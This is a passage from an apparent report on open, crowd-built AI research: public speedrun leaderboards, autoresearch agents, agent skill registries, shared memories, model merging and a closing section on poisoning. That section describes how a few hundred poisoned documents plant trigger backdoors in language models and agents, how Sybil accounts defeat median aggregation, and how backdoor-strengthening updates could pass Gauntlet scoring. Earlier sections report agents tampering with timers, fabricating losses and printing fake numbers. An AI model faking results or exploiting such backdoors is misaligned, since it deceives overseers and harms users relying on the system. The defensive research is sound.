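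At least one idea moved from this contest to the speedrun. A Parameter Golf entry had used exclusive self-attention, a published technique that removes from a layer's output whatever repeats the current token's information. The Yale students saw it on the leaderboard and tried removing all of the repeated information in three layers, but the loss stayed just above the speedrun's limit. The technique worked when they extended it to six layers and added 36 adjustable numbers, which let the model learn how much to remove in each place. Neither contest's organisers had to plan the exchange, since both leaderboards were public.

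Most Parameter Golf contestants used AI coding agents. Agents made it easier to try odd ideas and let less experienced people take part, but they also made the contest harder to run. On some days hundreds of entries arrived, more than the organisers could read, so they built an AI system to monitor submissions and flag some for a person to check. Maintainers of open-source software also receive large numbers of AI-written bug reports.

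When an entry that broke the rules got an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied the idea and built more invalid entries on it. Credit also became harder to assign, because many entries were small changes to the leading entry. OpenAI describes one entry as a combination of two earlier ones and "likely" a third, so even the organisers weren't sure whose work it contained.

### Agents that share their results

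In *autoresearch*, a project that Karpathy published in 2026, an AI agent does the contestant's job. It edits a training program, trains a small model for five minutes and keeps the edit if the loss falls. Shen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research*, write the rule like this, where P is the current program, Δ is the edit and L is the validation loss:

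accept Δ if L(P + Δ) < L(P)

Shen and colleagues found that a single agent following this rule soon stopped improving. They also tried several agents working in parallel, with a coordinator to merge their successes, and a team of specialists that discussed each change before testing it. Under the shorter of two time limits, the parallel agents found seven improvements in 50 rounds and the specialists found three, but the parallel agents kept adjusting the same few settings while the specialists made more varied changes.

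The agents in that study belonged to one research group, but anyone with an agent and a graphics card can join autoresearch@home. Baggio, one of its builders, compares it to SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to search for signals from other civilisations. Each agent reads the best program so far and the shared record of earlier experiments. It then tries an edit on its owner's card and publishes the result. If the loss is the lowest yet, the edited program becomes the starting point for everyone else.

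*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) gives better evidence on whether sharing helps, though its agents were looking for ways to prompt an existing model to solve mathematics problems, not to train one. Schmidgall and Moor set up a server where agents post research papers and search for earlier ones. The model answered 70.2% of the problems correctly at the start. Agents that read five earlier papers from the server before each project raised this to 78.2%, while agents without access to those papers stopped improving at about 73.8%.

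Three groups of agents sharing one server reached 79.8%, a gain of 1.6 percentage points, but they wrote 120 papers instead of 40 and cost $280 instead of $92. This is weak evidence for adding more groups, because the gain amounts to eight questions out of 500 and the agents had chosen their methods by how well they did on those same questions. Reading earlier work produced a larger gain.

A shared library of this kind also needs checking. Some of the agents' papers contained results that did not match the experiments. In some cases, the software that repaired faulty code deleted the method being tested and made the program print realistic numbers. Schmidgall and Moor had to check the code and its output by hand before reporting a score.

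Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, let a team of nine agents share more than papers. Every agent could read:

- the best program so far, with instructions for reproducing it
- a log of every experiment
- a list of dead ends, with the reason for rejecting each
- a forum where agents criticised proposals before anyone ran them

On Karpathy's training task, the team took 34 experiments to reach a loss that a single agent reached after 65. Gao and colleagues then started both from one of the team's best programs and gave them the same list of dead ends. The team accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments, and the single agent accepted none in 100. One of the seven was only a corrected measurement of the starting program. The team also used more language-model computing, because Gao and colleagues matched the number of experiments rather than the amount of computing.

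They also tested the system with parts of it switched off. Agents that shared nothing ended with a loss of 0.9833 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.9777 for the full system. Agents that shared everything but worked in preassigned teams also ended at 0.9833. Agents that formed their own teams and then kept them did better, at 0.9806. On this task, a shared memory helped when agents could choose their own lines of work, and helped more when they could later abandon a poor one. The result may not carry over to an open project, where strangers might not agree to switch teams.

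Agents have also relied heavily on ideas that people published. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. The best agent needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time. When the company required the agents to use only new ideas, they did not improve on the baseline. One part of the winning program came from a human contributor's public proposal, and the agent found that proposal only because the company had restarted the agent.

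In August 2026 Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 runs by 18 AI models, this time without internet access. The best model, Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, but the human record had by then moved to 2,600. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Agents can still set records, however. In June, according to Wang (2026), an automated system from the company Recursive cut the main speedrun record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34. More capable models have come out since, so people may not remain the main source of new ideas for long.

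### How luck gets into a shared program

The autoresearch rule accepts any edit that lowers the measured loss, which becomes a problem when many agents make many attempts. Suppose they test 2,300 edits that have no effect, running each one once. The measured losses will still vary around the true loss. If Φ(z) is the chance that one result is less than z standard deviations better than average, then Φ(z)²³⁰⁰ is the chance that this holds for all 2,300. This equals one half when Φ(z) ≈ 0.9997, or z ≈ 3.4, so the best of these edits will typically look about 3.4 standard deviations better than the original program.

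In the Yale students' tests, the unmodified program's loss varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.00145. The students' real improvement lowered the loss by 0.0045 compared with the old program at the same number of steps. A large enough search could produce a bigger apparent improvement by chance, because a run 3.4 standard deviations below the average would have a loss about 0.005 lower.

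A shared baseline makes the problem worse. Whenever a lucky run beats the best recorded loss, every agent adopts the edit behind it. Among equally good programs, the *k*th one tested has a 1 in *k* chance of being the best so far. If the original program counts as the first, the expected number of useless edits that agents adopt is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/2301 ≈ 7.3

These edits clutter the program, and the lucky score then blocks real progress. After 2,300 trials, an edit that improves the loss by one standard deviation needs another 2.4 standard deviations of luck to beat the recorded best, which happens less than 1% of the time. Re-running the baseline once for each comparison removes this barrier, but then a useless edit beats the baseline half the time, and one that worsens the loss by one standard deviation beats it about 24% of the time, so the baseline can drift in either direction.

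METR found that AI agents can mistake random variation for improvement. It had six models work on the speedrun, most of them with budgets of thousands of dollars, and then re-ran their best programs many times. The gains reported by two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 had a real gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 had one of about 1%. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only 60% of the first gain and 50% of the second, because some of the edits were fitted too closely to the exact target, such as one that stopped training the first time the loss touched 3.28.

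The simplest remedy is to repeat promising experiments with fresh seeds (the numbers that set a run's random choices). The new runs played no part in the selection, so there is no reason to expect their results to be lucky. Suppose a project keeps only edits that look at least two standard deviations better in one run. About 52 of the 2,300 useless edits will pass by chance. Repeating each of them with eight fresh seeds takes about 420 extra runs. If the project then applies a test that a useless edit has a 1% chance of passing, it will accept about half a useless edit on average. Giving all 2,300 edits eight runs and applying the same 1% test would take 18,400 runs and accept about 23 useless edits.

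A strict first test also rejects good ideas. An edit that helps by one standard deviation has only a 16% chance of looking two standard deviations better in a single run. The Yale students used a more lenient test, dropping about a third of their ideas after one run and typically giving the rest eight. AutoScientists runs an edit on a second seed if the gain is small enough to be noise. Prime Intellect's August test required eight runs on seeds that the agents could not change, with an average loss below 3.27859 instead of 3.28, so that an attempt would pass by luck alone about once in a thousand times.

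Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has used a more efficient method for years. Volunteers lend their computers to a testing network called Fishtest, which plays the current version against one with a proposed change. A typical test is designed to distinguish a change that adds nothing from one that adds two points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. Two points is a small gain that would raise the new version's expected score against the current one from 50% to about 50.3%.

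Fishtest does not fix the number of games in advance. As the results come in, it calculates how many times more likely they would be if the change added two points than if it added nothing:

R = P(results if +2 Elo) / P(results if +0 Elo)

It accepts the change if R reaches 19 and rejects it if R falls to 1/19. Bad changes usually fail early, which leaves more computing power for the doubtful ones. A useless change passes about 5% of the time. Any change that passes then faces a second test with slower games. If that test is equally strict, about one useless change in 400 passes both, or roughly six out of 2,300. Harmful changes pass even less often. The tests may need tens of thousands of games, but volunteers can play them separately, without the fast connections that training a model requires.

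### Cheap scores and large models

In all of these projects, checking an idea costs much less than finding one. An 85-second speedrun on eight chips uses about 0.19 chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, ten such runs cost less than $6, not counting the time to set them up, while METR estimates that it takes $2,500 worth of human work to find a 1% improvement. Organisers can test strangers' ideas because a bad one wastes little money. But METR warns that the true effect of a method meant for frontier models may not be clear until someone has spent millions of dollars on training.

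People also have to be able to trust the score. In early versions of METR's test, agents tried to cheat by tampering with the timer or making up the loss. METR then kept the timer and the loss calculation in files the agents could not edit, and checked that each model was untrained at the start. A public contest needs similar protection, since a false record misleads everyone who builds on it.

Gains on small models carry over only partly to larger ones. Jordan applied the speedrun's October 2024 methods to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times larger than the speedrun's. Training it to match the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version, a 2.5-fold reduction. On the small model, those methods had been about 3.5 times faster than the original program. The two tests measured success differently, but the comparison suggests that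 much of the benefit, though not all, carried over. Jordan agreed that some of the speedrun's tricks were unlikely to work at large scale.

Some improvements are also more likely than others to carry over to other models. Muon changes how any weight table learns, so it had a good chance of helping other models, while the best number of training steps for a 124-million-parameter model is of little use for training a different one. The speedrun's maintainer described the agents' edits for METR as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. A race rewards both kinds of change equally if they save the same amount of time. METR points to research in which the largest efficiency gains came from methods that help more as models grow, and a contest at one small size can't identify those methods.

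Marin, the laboratory that builds language models in public, has to make these decisions for much larger models. One speedrun in early 2025 took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, estimated at six operations per parameter per token. Marin's largest model uses only about 23 billion of its parameters for each token, so training it on 18 trillion tokens required an estimated 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly five million times as much. Such a run is too expensive to repeat on eight seeds, so Marin has to rely on small trials and on reviewers' judgment of which results will hold up.

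Marin's rules help with some of the weaknesses of a race. Public predictions make it harder for contributors to present a lucky outcome as the expected one, and public experiment pages let outsiders learn from failures that a list of records would leave out. Marin shows that a laboratory can develop a large model in the open, but it offers much less evidence that a crowd can design one, because a small paid team does most of the work. Its models lag behind the best open-weight ones, which could be due to data and computing as much as to training methods.

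A crowd also needs a metric to work on, and METR notes that many parts of AI research do not have one. Prediction error is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but nobody has an equally good measure of a model's honesty. An open competition based on a poor measure of safety could produce thousands of entries that raise the score without making any model safer.

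## Do shared libraries of skills, experience and model parts make AI systems better?

A better training method helps only when somebody trains a new model. People can also improve an existing agent by giving it written instructions, records of what other agents did, or extra trained parts. Contributors can make most of these separately, which avoids much of the trouble of training one set of weights together. But the agent then has to find the right contribution and use it well.

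### What a skill contains

An agent skill is a folder of files about one kind of task. It must include a text file called SKILL.md with the skill's name, a short description and instructions. It may also include scripts, templates and reference documents. A skill for comparing a PDF with a spreadsheet, for example, might explain how to extract the tables and supply a script that flags cells whose values differ. The typical instruction file is about 1,200 tokens, or roughly two pages.

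An agent runs inside a harness, the software that connects the model to files and tools. At the start of a task, the harness shows the model the name and description of each skill, about 30 tokens per skill. If the model judges a skill relevant, it opens the full instructions, then any scripts it needs. An agent with 1,000 typical skills therefore starts by reading about 30,000 tokens instead of 1.2 million.

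According to its official site, the Agent Skills format was developed by Anthropic and then released as an open standard, which a growing number of products support. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called the specification tiny and "heavily under-specified". Two harnesses can therefore handle the same skill quite differently.

Anyone can publish a skill in a public registry. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million public skills in spring 2026, up from 37,000 in January, although a skill that appears in several sources counts more than once. A registry lets an agent improve without changing the model's weights. A new skill takes effect as soon as an agent loads it, it works with any model whose harness supports the format, and users can delete it if it does harm.

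Skills also meet Benkler's conditions for peer production. People can write them independently, most are short, and adding a folder to a catalogue costs almost nothing. The hard part is choosing among millions of skills of uncertain quality. (A few contain malicious instructions, but an honest skill can also make an agent worse.)

### When somebody picks the skills

SkillsBench measures what skills can do under good conditions. Its 87 tasks come from 400 that 142 contributors submitted. Each task has hand-picked skills and an automatic test of the result. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, normally three times with the skills and three times without.

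With skills, the average pass rate rose 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9% to 50.5%, which eliminated about a quarter of the failures. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. MiniMax M2.7, one of the weaker models, passed 34.9% of the time with skills, slightly more than the stronger GLM 5.1 did without them. Gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics (9.7), probably because models can already use more of the standard procedures in mathematics.

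Agents did not get the same benefit from skills they wrote themselves. When three of the combinations had to write their own skills before starting, their pass rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. The agents confidently included wrong information in some of these skills, and writing them took effort that could have gone into the task. Compact skills also helped more than long ones, adding 19 points compared with only 0.7 for skills that amounted to comprehensive documentation.

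The average probably overstates how much a skill would help on a randomly chosen task, since the organisers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Researchers also disagree about how general the hand-picked skills are. Li and colleagues required each skill to cover a class of problems and checked that it did not leak the answer. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, objected that some skills come close to leaking it. For example, one task asks for the days on which rivers flooded at certain stations, and its three skills explain how to download the water levels, where to find the flood thresholds and how to count the days.

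### When the agent has to search

Liu and colleagues collected 34,198 real skills from public repositories and made the test harder one step at a time. They ran 84 of the SkillsBench tasks three times each. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed.

| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked skills and an order to load them all | 55.4 | 41.2 |
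| Hand-picked skills to load if it chose | 51.2 | 31.6 |
| Hand-picked skills among distracting ones | 43.5 | 33.7 |
| A search of the collection, with the hand-picked skills added | 40.1 | 26.7 |
| A search of the collection alone | 38.4 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 20.5 |

Claude gained 20 points under the best conditions and 3 under the most realistic. Most of the difference, about 12 points, arose when Claude had to choose which skills to open, before it had to search for any. When only the hand-picked skills were available, it opened all of them in 49% of attempts, and adding distracting skills reduced this to 31%. Li and colleagues had concluded that agents usually discover the skills they need, but they counted opening any one of a task's skills as success.

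Claude's score fell another 3.4 points when it had to search for skills. The best search method put about 65% of the hand-picked skills among its first five results, compared with 47% for a single search using the task description. Removing the hand-picked skills from the collection lowered the score by a further 1.7 points, because the remaining skills only partly fitted the tasks. With those skills removed, Claude opened a skill in only 16% of attempts.

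An agent that opens a skill may still be unable to follow it. A third model, Kimi K2.5, opened skills much more often than Claude did, yet ordering it to load every one made no difference. With only general public skills available, Kimi and Qwen scored 2.0 and 0.8 points lower than with none. Those drops are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that a large public library helped either model on these tasks.

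Liu and colleagues recovered some of the loss by letting the agent attempt the task first, then rewrite the skills it had found into a new one. This raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the hand-picked skills, but did not help without them. Results were better on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computing tasks not designed with skills in mind. Claude passed 57.7% of the time without skills, 61.4% with public skills and 65.5% after rewriting them. Some of the last gain may come from the practice attempt.

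Rewriting is expensive. *SkillSeek* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with an ordinary two-stage search, in which one small model shortlists 20 skills and another re-ranks them. On the same collection, both methods gave Qwen an average score of 44.2%, up from 35.2% without skills. Rewriting raised the total cost from $27.41 to $51.30, while the ordinary search added less than 50 cents. Yang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the two methods may not perform equally well, but the difference in cost is large. Loading an entire library of 192 skills used 59% more tokens and gave no improvement.

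### Rival skills for the same task

A registry may offer dozens of skills for one job, and the one that looks most relevant is not always the most useful. Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested this in autumn 2026 in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*. They first gave the SkillsBench skills to three models in three harnesses. Every combination of model and harness improved on average, but on 32 of the 87 tasks the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others.

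One of those tasks was to schedule blocks of exams. Its skills recommended integer programming, an exact but demanding method. In the Codex harness, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed all three attempts without skills but ran out of time in all three with them. GPT-5.5 passed every attempt with the same skills and harness, switching to a simpler method in one attempt after integer programming failed. Skills also widened the gap between GPT-5.5 and the much weaker Qwen3.5-27B from 11 points to 19 in one harness, so a shared library does not necessarily help weak models catch up.

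For 23 tasks that came with a single skill, the researchers then found five public alternatives to that skill. They drew these from 37,596 skills, after discarding incomplete entries, duplicates and anything with fewer than 100 downloads. An AI model ranked the alternatives by relevance, and the agents tried each one three times.

| Model and harness | No skill | Most relevant public skill | First choice after re-ranking | SkillsBench skill |
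|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 36.2% | 42.0% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenClaw | 29.0% | 40.6% | 44.9% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, OpenCode | 17.4% | 14.5% | 20.3% | 18.8% |

The most relevant public skill helped two of the three models, a more encouraging result than Claude's 3 points in the earlier study. However, the researchers searched for and chose the skills themselves, and they told the agents to use them. In 16 of the 69 combinations of task and model, a lower-ranked skill did better than the top-ranked one.

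The re-ranking looked at what each skill would actually do. An AI model divided the task into basic operations and judged whether the skill fully supported each one, partly supported it, omitted it or conflicted with the task's requirements. If F, P and C are the numbers of full, partial and conflicting judgments, and N is the number of operations, then

match = (F + 0.5P − C) / N

A skill that fully supports two of four operations, partly supports one and conflicts with one scores (2 + 0.5 − 1)/4 = 0.375. One task required the agent to clean up laboratory results in mixed units. The most relevant skill could convert units, but only if the agent already knew which units the data used. The second most relevant skill covered more of the work because it had reference ranges for spotting suspicious values.

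Re-ranking raised the pass rates by 4.35 to 5.80 points, or only three or four extra successes in 69 attempts. Cheng and colleagues also devised the method after studying the same tasks, so it needs testing on new ones.

Picking skills one at a time can also produce duplicates. If two skills clean data and a third draws charts, a relevance ranking may return both cleaning skills for a job that needs a chart. *Skill-Composer* (2026) proposes choosing the smallest set that covers everything the task needs. An agent with several skills also benefits from a plan for combining them. For 41 tasks with at least three skills each, Cheng and colleagues wrote plans specifying which files each skill should pass to the next. The plans raised pass rates by 6.5 to 11.4 points over the same skills without a plan, but a person had to write each one.

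### Learning from other agents' work

Writing a skill takes deliberate effort, but an agent produces a record of its actions whenever it works. Sharing these records could save other agents from solving the same problems again, as autoresearch@home tries to do with training experiments.

Kim, He and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, built a shared memory from the successful attempts of more than 30 models. They cut each attempt into short pieces and indexed each piece by the task and the steps that led up to it. An agent in a similar situation can retrieve a piece and see the next five steps that worked. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the memory raised the success rate from 47% to 55%. On WebArena, which tests agents on websites, the success rate rose from 18% to 20%, or about two more tasks out of 88.

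Choosing records by their usefulness worked better than choosing them by similarity, at least for the chores in ALFWorld. The researchers measured how much each record changed an agent's score compared with an attempt without it, then trained a small program to predict that change. Agents using the best version succeeded in 64% of ALFWorld tasks. Three contributors had supplied 98.6% of the memory. The other 31 had supplied only 1.4% of it, but 32% of the records that agents retrieved. Rewarding contributors by volume would therefore have badly undervalued most of them.

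An agent can also make mistakes by relying on records from another person's agent, since people want things done differently. A procedure for writing a program may be useful to a whole company, but one employee's way of naming variables is not. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a system that pools procedures but keeps each user's preferences private. A shared entry might instruct an agent to check the user's naming convention without including the convention itself.

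In a web navigation test with 20 simulated users, none of whom had earlier experience of the websites, ShareMem raised the share of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 points over private memory alone. The gain disappeared when nearly all the tasks involved sites the user already knew. It also almost disappeared when the researchers built the memory from agents' own attempts, including failed actions, instead of human demonstrations. Pooled experience is therefore most useful to users who are new to a site, provided that someone checks its quality.

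Hu and colleagues also tried sharing the preferences, labelling each one with its owner and telling the agents not to apply other people's. In an audit of failed tasks, an AI judge confirmed that agents had still applied someone else's preferences in about 3.4% of cases, and in nearly 11% for one model on coding tasks. A memory that kept every new entry grew to more than 460 entries and gave worse results than one of 40 or fewer that the system kept revising.

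### Ratings instead of records

Agents can also share opinions about the tools and websites they use. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, built Cairn, a service where an agent checks a tool's rating before using it and submits its own afterwards. Each rating runs from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless). If a tool has *n* recent ratings that add up to *S*, its score is

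c × (S + 1)/(n + 2) + (1 − c) × 0.5, where c = n/(n + 3)

An unrated tool scores 0.5. One rating of zero lowers this only to 0.46, so a single bad report can't ruin a tool's reputation, but ten zeros lower it to 0.18. Ratings lose half their weight every three days because tools can break or improve. After three days without a new rating, the tool with ten zeros would rise to 0.28.

In simulations, the system became much worse at identifying unreliable agents when agents refused to deal with those that had low scores. The low-scoring agents received no new ratings, and their old ones expired. A community therefore has to keep testing what it distrusts. Negative ratings were also harder to find than positive ones. When Chard and colleagues searched real ratings using a description of the task, the right tool appeared in the first five results 72% of the time, but only 34% if its ratings were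 mostly bad.

An AI judge's ratings of comments by 5,000 agents on the social network Moltbook had almost no correlation (0.03) with the upvotes the agents had received. This is a reason to distrust registries that rank skills by popularity measures such as downloads, though the finding is about comments rather than skills. Chard and colleagues did not test whether agents that consult Cairn complete more tasks.

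### Building a model the way people build software

Skills and records leave the model itself unchanged. The computer scientist Colin Raffel (2021), in *A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software*, wanted communities to improve the weights too. He pointed out that thousands of fixes and additions had gone into the programming language Python since its first release, while developers usually left a published model as it was until a better one replaced it. He proposed borrowing the methods of software projects:

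1. A contributor trains a small change to the current model, called a patch.
2. Automatic tests measure how the patch affects the model's performance on many tasks.
3. Maintainers accept the patch and merge it with other people's.
4. They publish a numbered version, so that users know whether their own additions will still work.

The patches have to be small enough to send and store. Raffel and his colleagues found that training as few as 0.5% of a model's weights could work about as well as training all of them. Contributors can also train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while leaving the original weights unchanged. A common kind called LoRA represents the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. For a 4,096-by-4,096 table, the full change has 16.8 million numbers, while two tables of 4,096 by 16 have 131,000 in total, or 0.8% as many. People can exchange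 adapters almost as easily as skills, but an adapter generally works only with the model it was trained on.

Testing is more of a problem. Software tests are often quick, but Raffel noted that testing each proposed patch to a pretrained model could mean training the model further on dozens of tasks. He suggested testing one model on many tasks without retraining it for each, which is how developers now evaluate most language models.

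### When averaging works

The simplest way to merge models is to average their weights. This can fail completely for models trained separately, as in the two-unit network example, so it works best for models that come from the same trained original and have not drifted far from it. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes ColD Fusion, which averages weights in repeated rounds, much as DiLoCo does, but starts from a pretrained model. This can keep improving the shared model without contributors sharing their data.

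Models trained from a common starting point can still conflict when merged. Suppose one contributor trains a model on medicine and raises a certain weight by 0.4, while another trains it on law and lowers the same weight by 0.2. Averaging the two changes raises the weight by 0.1, which is too little for medicine and in the wrong direction for law. Raffel and a colleague developed a method that gives more influence to the model for which a weight matters more. If this weight is nine times as important for medicine, the merged change is (9 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.2)/10 = 0.34. This keeps most of the change for medicine but moves the weight further in the wrong direction for law, which does little harm only if the weight is unimportant for law.

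Recent tests still have not found a reliable method for merging models. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) describes attempts to teach instruction-following models new languages by merging them with models trained on text in those languages. Simple averaging did best in most cases but worst for Basque, the language with the least available text. Giving more weight to the model trained on the new language also tended to make the merged model worse at following instructions. Because merging two good models can produce a bad one, a project that merges strangers' contributions has to test each combination.

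### Adding parts instead of averaging them

Contributors can avoid some of these conflicts by keeping their parts separate. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a model designed for organisations that cannot share their data, such as hospitals. It is a mixture of experts, a model with several alternative modules in each layer and a router that selects which ones process each token.

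Modules that owners train in complete isolation become too different to work together. In FlexOlmo, each owner therefore starts with two copies of a module from a public model and trains one on their own data while the other stays frozen, so the new module learns to work alongside the public one. Because every owner uses the same frozen module, the new modules also tend to be compatible with each other. Each owner also trains a short list of numbers that represents the kind of text their module suits, and the combined router uses these lists to choose modules.

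Across 31 tests, the combined model scored on average 41% higher than the public model in relative terms, so a score of 30 would become about 42. It also beat earlier ways of merging models, including averaging, by 10.1%. The combination helped on some tests where no single owner's data had. An owner who withdraws can have their module removed, along with everything it learned from their data, without retraining the rest.

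So far this is a demonstration under favourable conditions. Shi and colleagues acted as all the data owners, using seven collections they chose to resemble private data. Real owners would vary more in skill and care. The model also grows with every contributor, and its largest version had 37 billion parameters. Training a module takes a lot of computing power, so the method suits a hospital or a publisher much better than a volunteer with a laptop.

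## Can a few bad contributors corrupt the result?

An open project has to guard against deliberate harm as well as honest mistakes. Poisoning means contributing material meant to make a shared system misbehave. A hostile contributor can poison the data a model learns from, the updates participants send during training, or the components people install afterwards, such as agent skills.

### Poisoned data

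People often assume that a large dataset dilutes a few bad documents. For a model's general quality, it does. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with a varying corrupted share ε and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, roughly followed

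Δ ≈ Cεᵃ

where C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. The damage shrinks along with the corrupted share. If a were 1, for instance, halving the share would halve the damage.

An attacker may want to plant a backdoor rather than make the whole model worse. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The model behaves normally the rest of the time, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. Training on clean text probably does little to remove it, since such text rarely contains the trigger.

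In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many documents it takes to create a backdoor in a model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models more text, normally about 20 tokens per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They repeated each run with three random seeds and trained 72 models in all.

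The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data (420,000 tokens out of 260 billion). Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the dataset. Larger datasets are therefore no harder to poison, and they give an attacker more places to insert poisoned documents.

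Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other experiments. In one, they taught a half-trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

But these behaviours are simple, and the models were small by today's standards. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

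A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more dangerous behaviour would persist in a working agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then turned the models into agents using only clean data, and the backdoor survived. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 93% of test requests. The rates for the smaller agents were 52% and 13%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ability tests.

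This attack used far more poisoned documents than the gibberish one, since a share of 0.1% came to roughly 500,000. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the weaker trigger, the largest agent issued the command on only 1.4% of requests, again with 32 tries at each, and that figure comes from a single training run. So 250 documents is not a general threshold for taking over a model. But larger models were easier to poison across the range of sizes that Hu and colleagues tested, and frontier models are far larger than those.

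Volunteer datasets and web text are vulnerable in different ways. OpenAssistant's volunteers contributed about 12 messages each on average, so 21 of them could have supplied 250 messages, as could one very active volunteer. But the whole collection was small enough for the organisers to have people read every message. Nobody can read a trillion tokens of web pages, and automatic filters have little evidence to detect poisoned text that looks like ordinary prose.

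### Poisoned updates

A plain average of participants' updates puts no limit on what one of them can do. Suppose ten participants each propose a change to the same weight. Nine honest ones send 1 and a saboteur sends −100:

(9 × 1 − 100) / 10 = −9.1

The weight moves about nine times as far as the honest participants wanted, and in the wrong direction. The median, the middle value after sorting, stays at 1.

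Rules that limit the effect of extreme values are called robust aggregation. Besides taking the median, an organiser can drop the highest and lowest values before averaging, or cap the size of each update. The median works only if most participants are honest. With four saboteurs out of ten, the median is still 1, but with six it is −100. It also works best when honest participants roughly agree. If only one of ten has any Basque text, and only that person's update raises a certain weight, the median leaves that weight unchanged and the model learns nothing from the Basque text.

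A Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many, breaks the assumption of an honest majority. If the saboteur opens ten accounts, the network receives 19 values and the middle one is −100. Nine of the ten people are still honest, but they hold fewer than half the accounts. A permissionless network therefore has to make extra accounts hard to obtain, or judge each contribution by its effect on the model.

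Covenant-72B did some of both. It used a scoring system called Gauntlet, which *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) introduced with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. A validator program first runs checks that take little compute on many participants. It checks that each update arrived on time and in the right format, and that the participant's copy of the model is no more than about three steps out of date. In the smaller run, each failure cut a participant's score by a quarter, so five in a row cut it by 76%.

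The expensive check measures how far an update lowers the prediction error. If θ stands for the current weights, Δ for the update, β for a small step size and L for the loss on a sample of text, then

score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

These scores vary between rounds even when a participant changes nothing. The validator therefore uses them only to rank the participants it has just tested, and combines many such rankings into a rating for each participant, much like a chess rating. It multiplies this rating by a running score from another check, which tests whether the participant trained on its assigned data. Only the participants with the best final scores contribute to the shared model.

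For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues scaled contributions to the median size. In the example above, this would shrink the saboteur's −100 to −1 and change the average from −9.1 to 0.8. Scaling limits how much one participant can move the average, but it does not correct the direction of a bad contribution.

Gauntlet discourages multiple accounts mainly through money. In the smaller run, rewards grew with the square of a participant's lead over the lowest score, so someone 10 points ahead earned as much as 100 participants who were each one point ahead. A person with ten graphics cards therefore earns more by running them as one participant. This doesn't deter a saboteur who doesn't care about the reward. Covenant's hardware requirement was a more useful barrier. At eight chips per participant, filling 11 of the 20 places in a round would have taken 88 B200 chips. A prankster couldn't easily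 get that many, but a company or a government could.

The scoring can also miss harmful updates from a single account. In the smaller run, the network combined 15 updates per round but could test the usefulness of only five. A participant with a good record could have a harmful update accepted before their rating fell. Lidin and colleagues acknowledged this risk, and the risk that some malicious behaviour would escape the scoring entirely.

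Backdoors are the clearest example of the latter risk. Gauntlet measures loss on ordinary text, where a backdoor's trigger is unlikely to appear. An update that combined honest training with changes that strengthened a backdoor could probably still earn a good score. The saboteur doesn't need to be a participant, either. Most of Covenant's training data was public web text, so an honest participant could have trained on a poisoned page and sent an update that passed every check.

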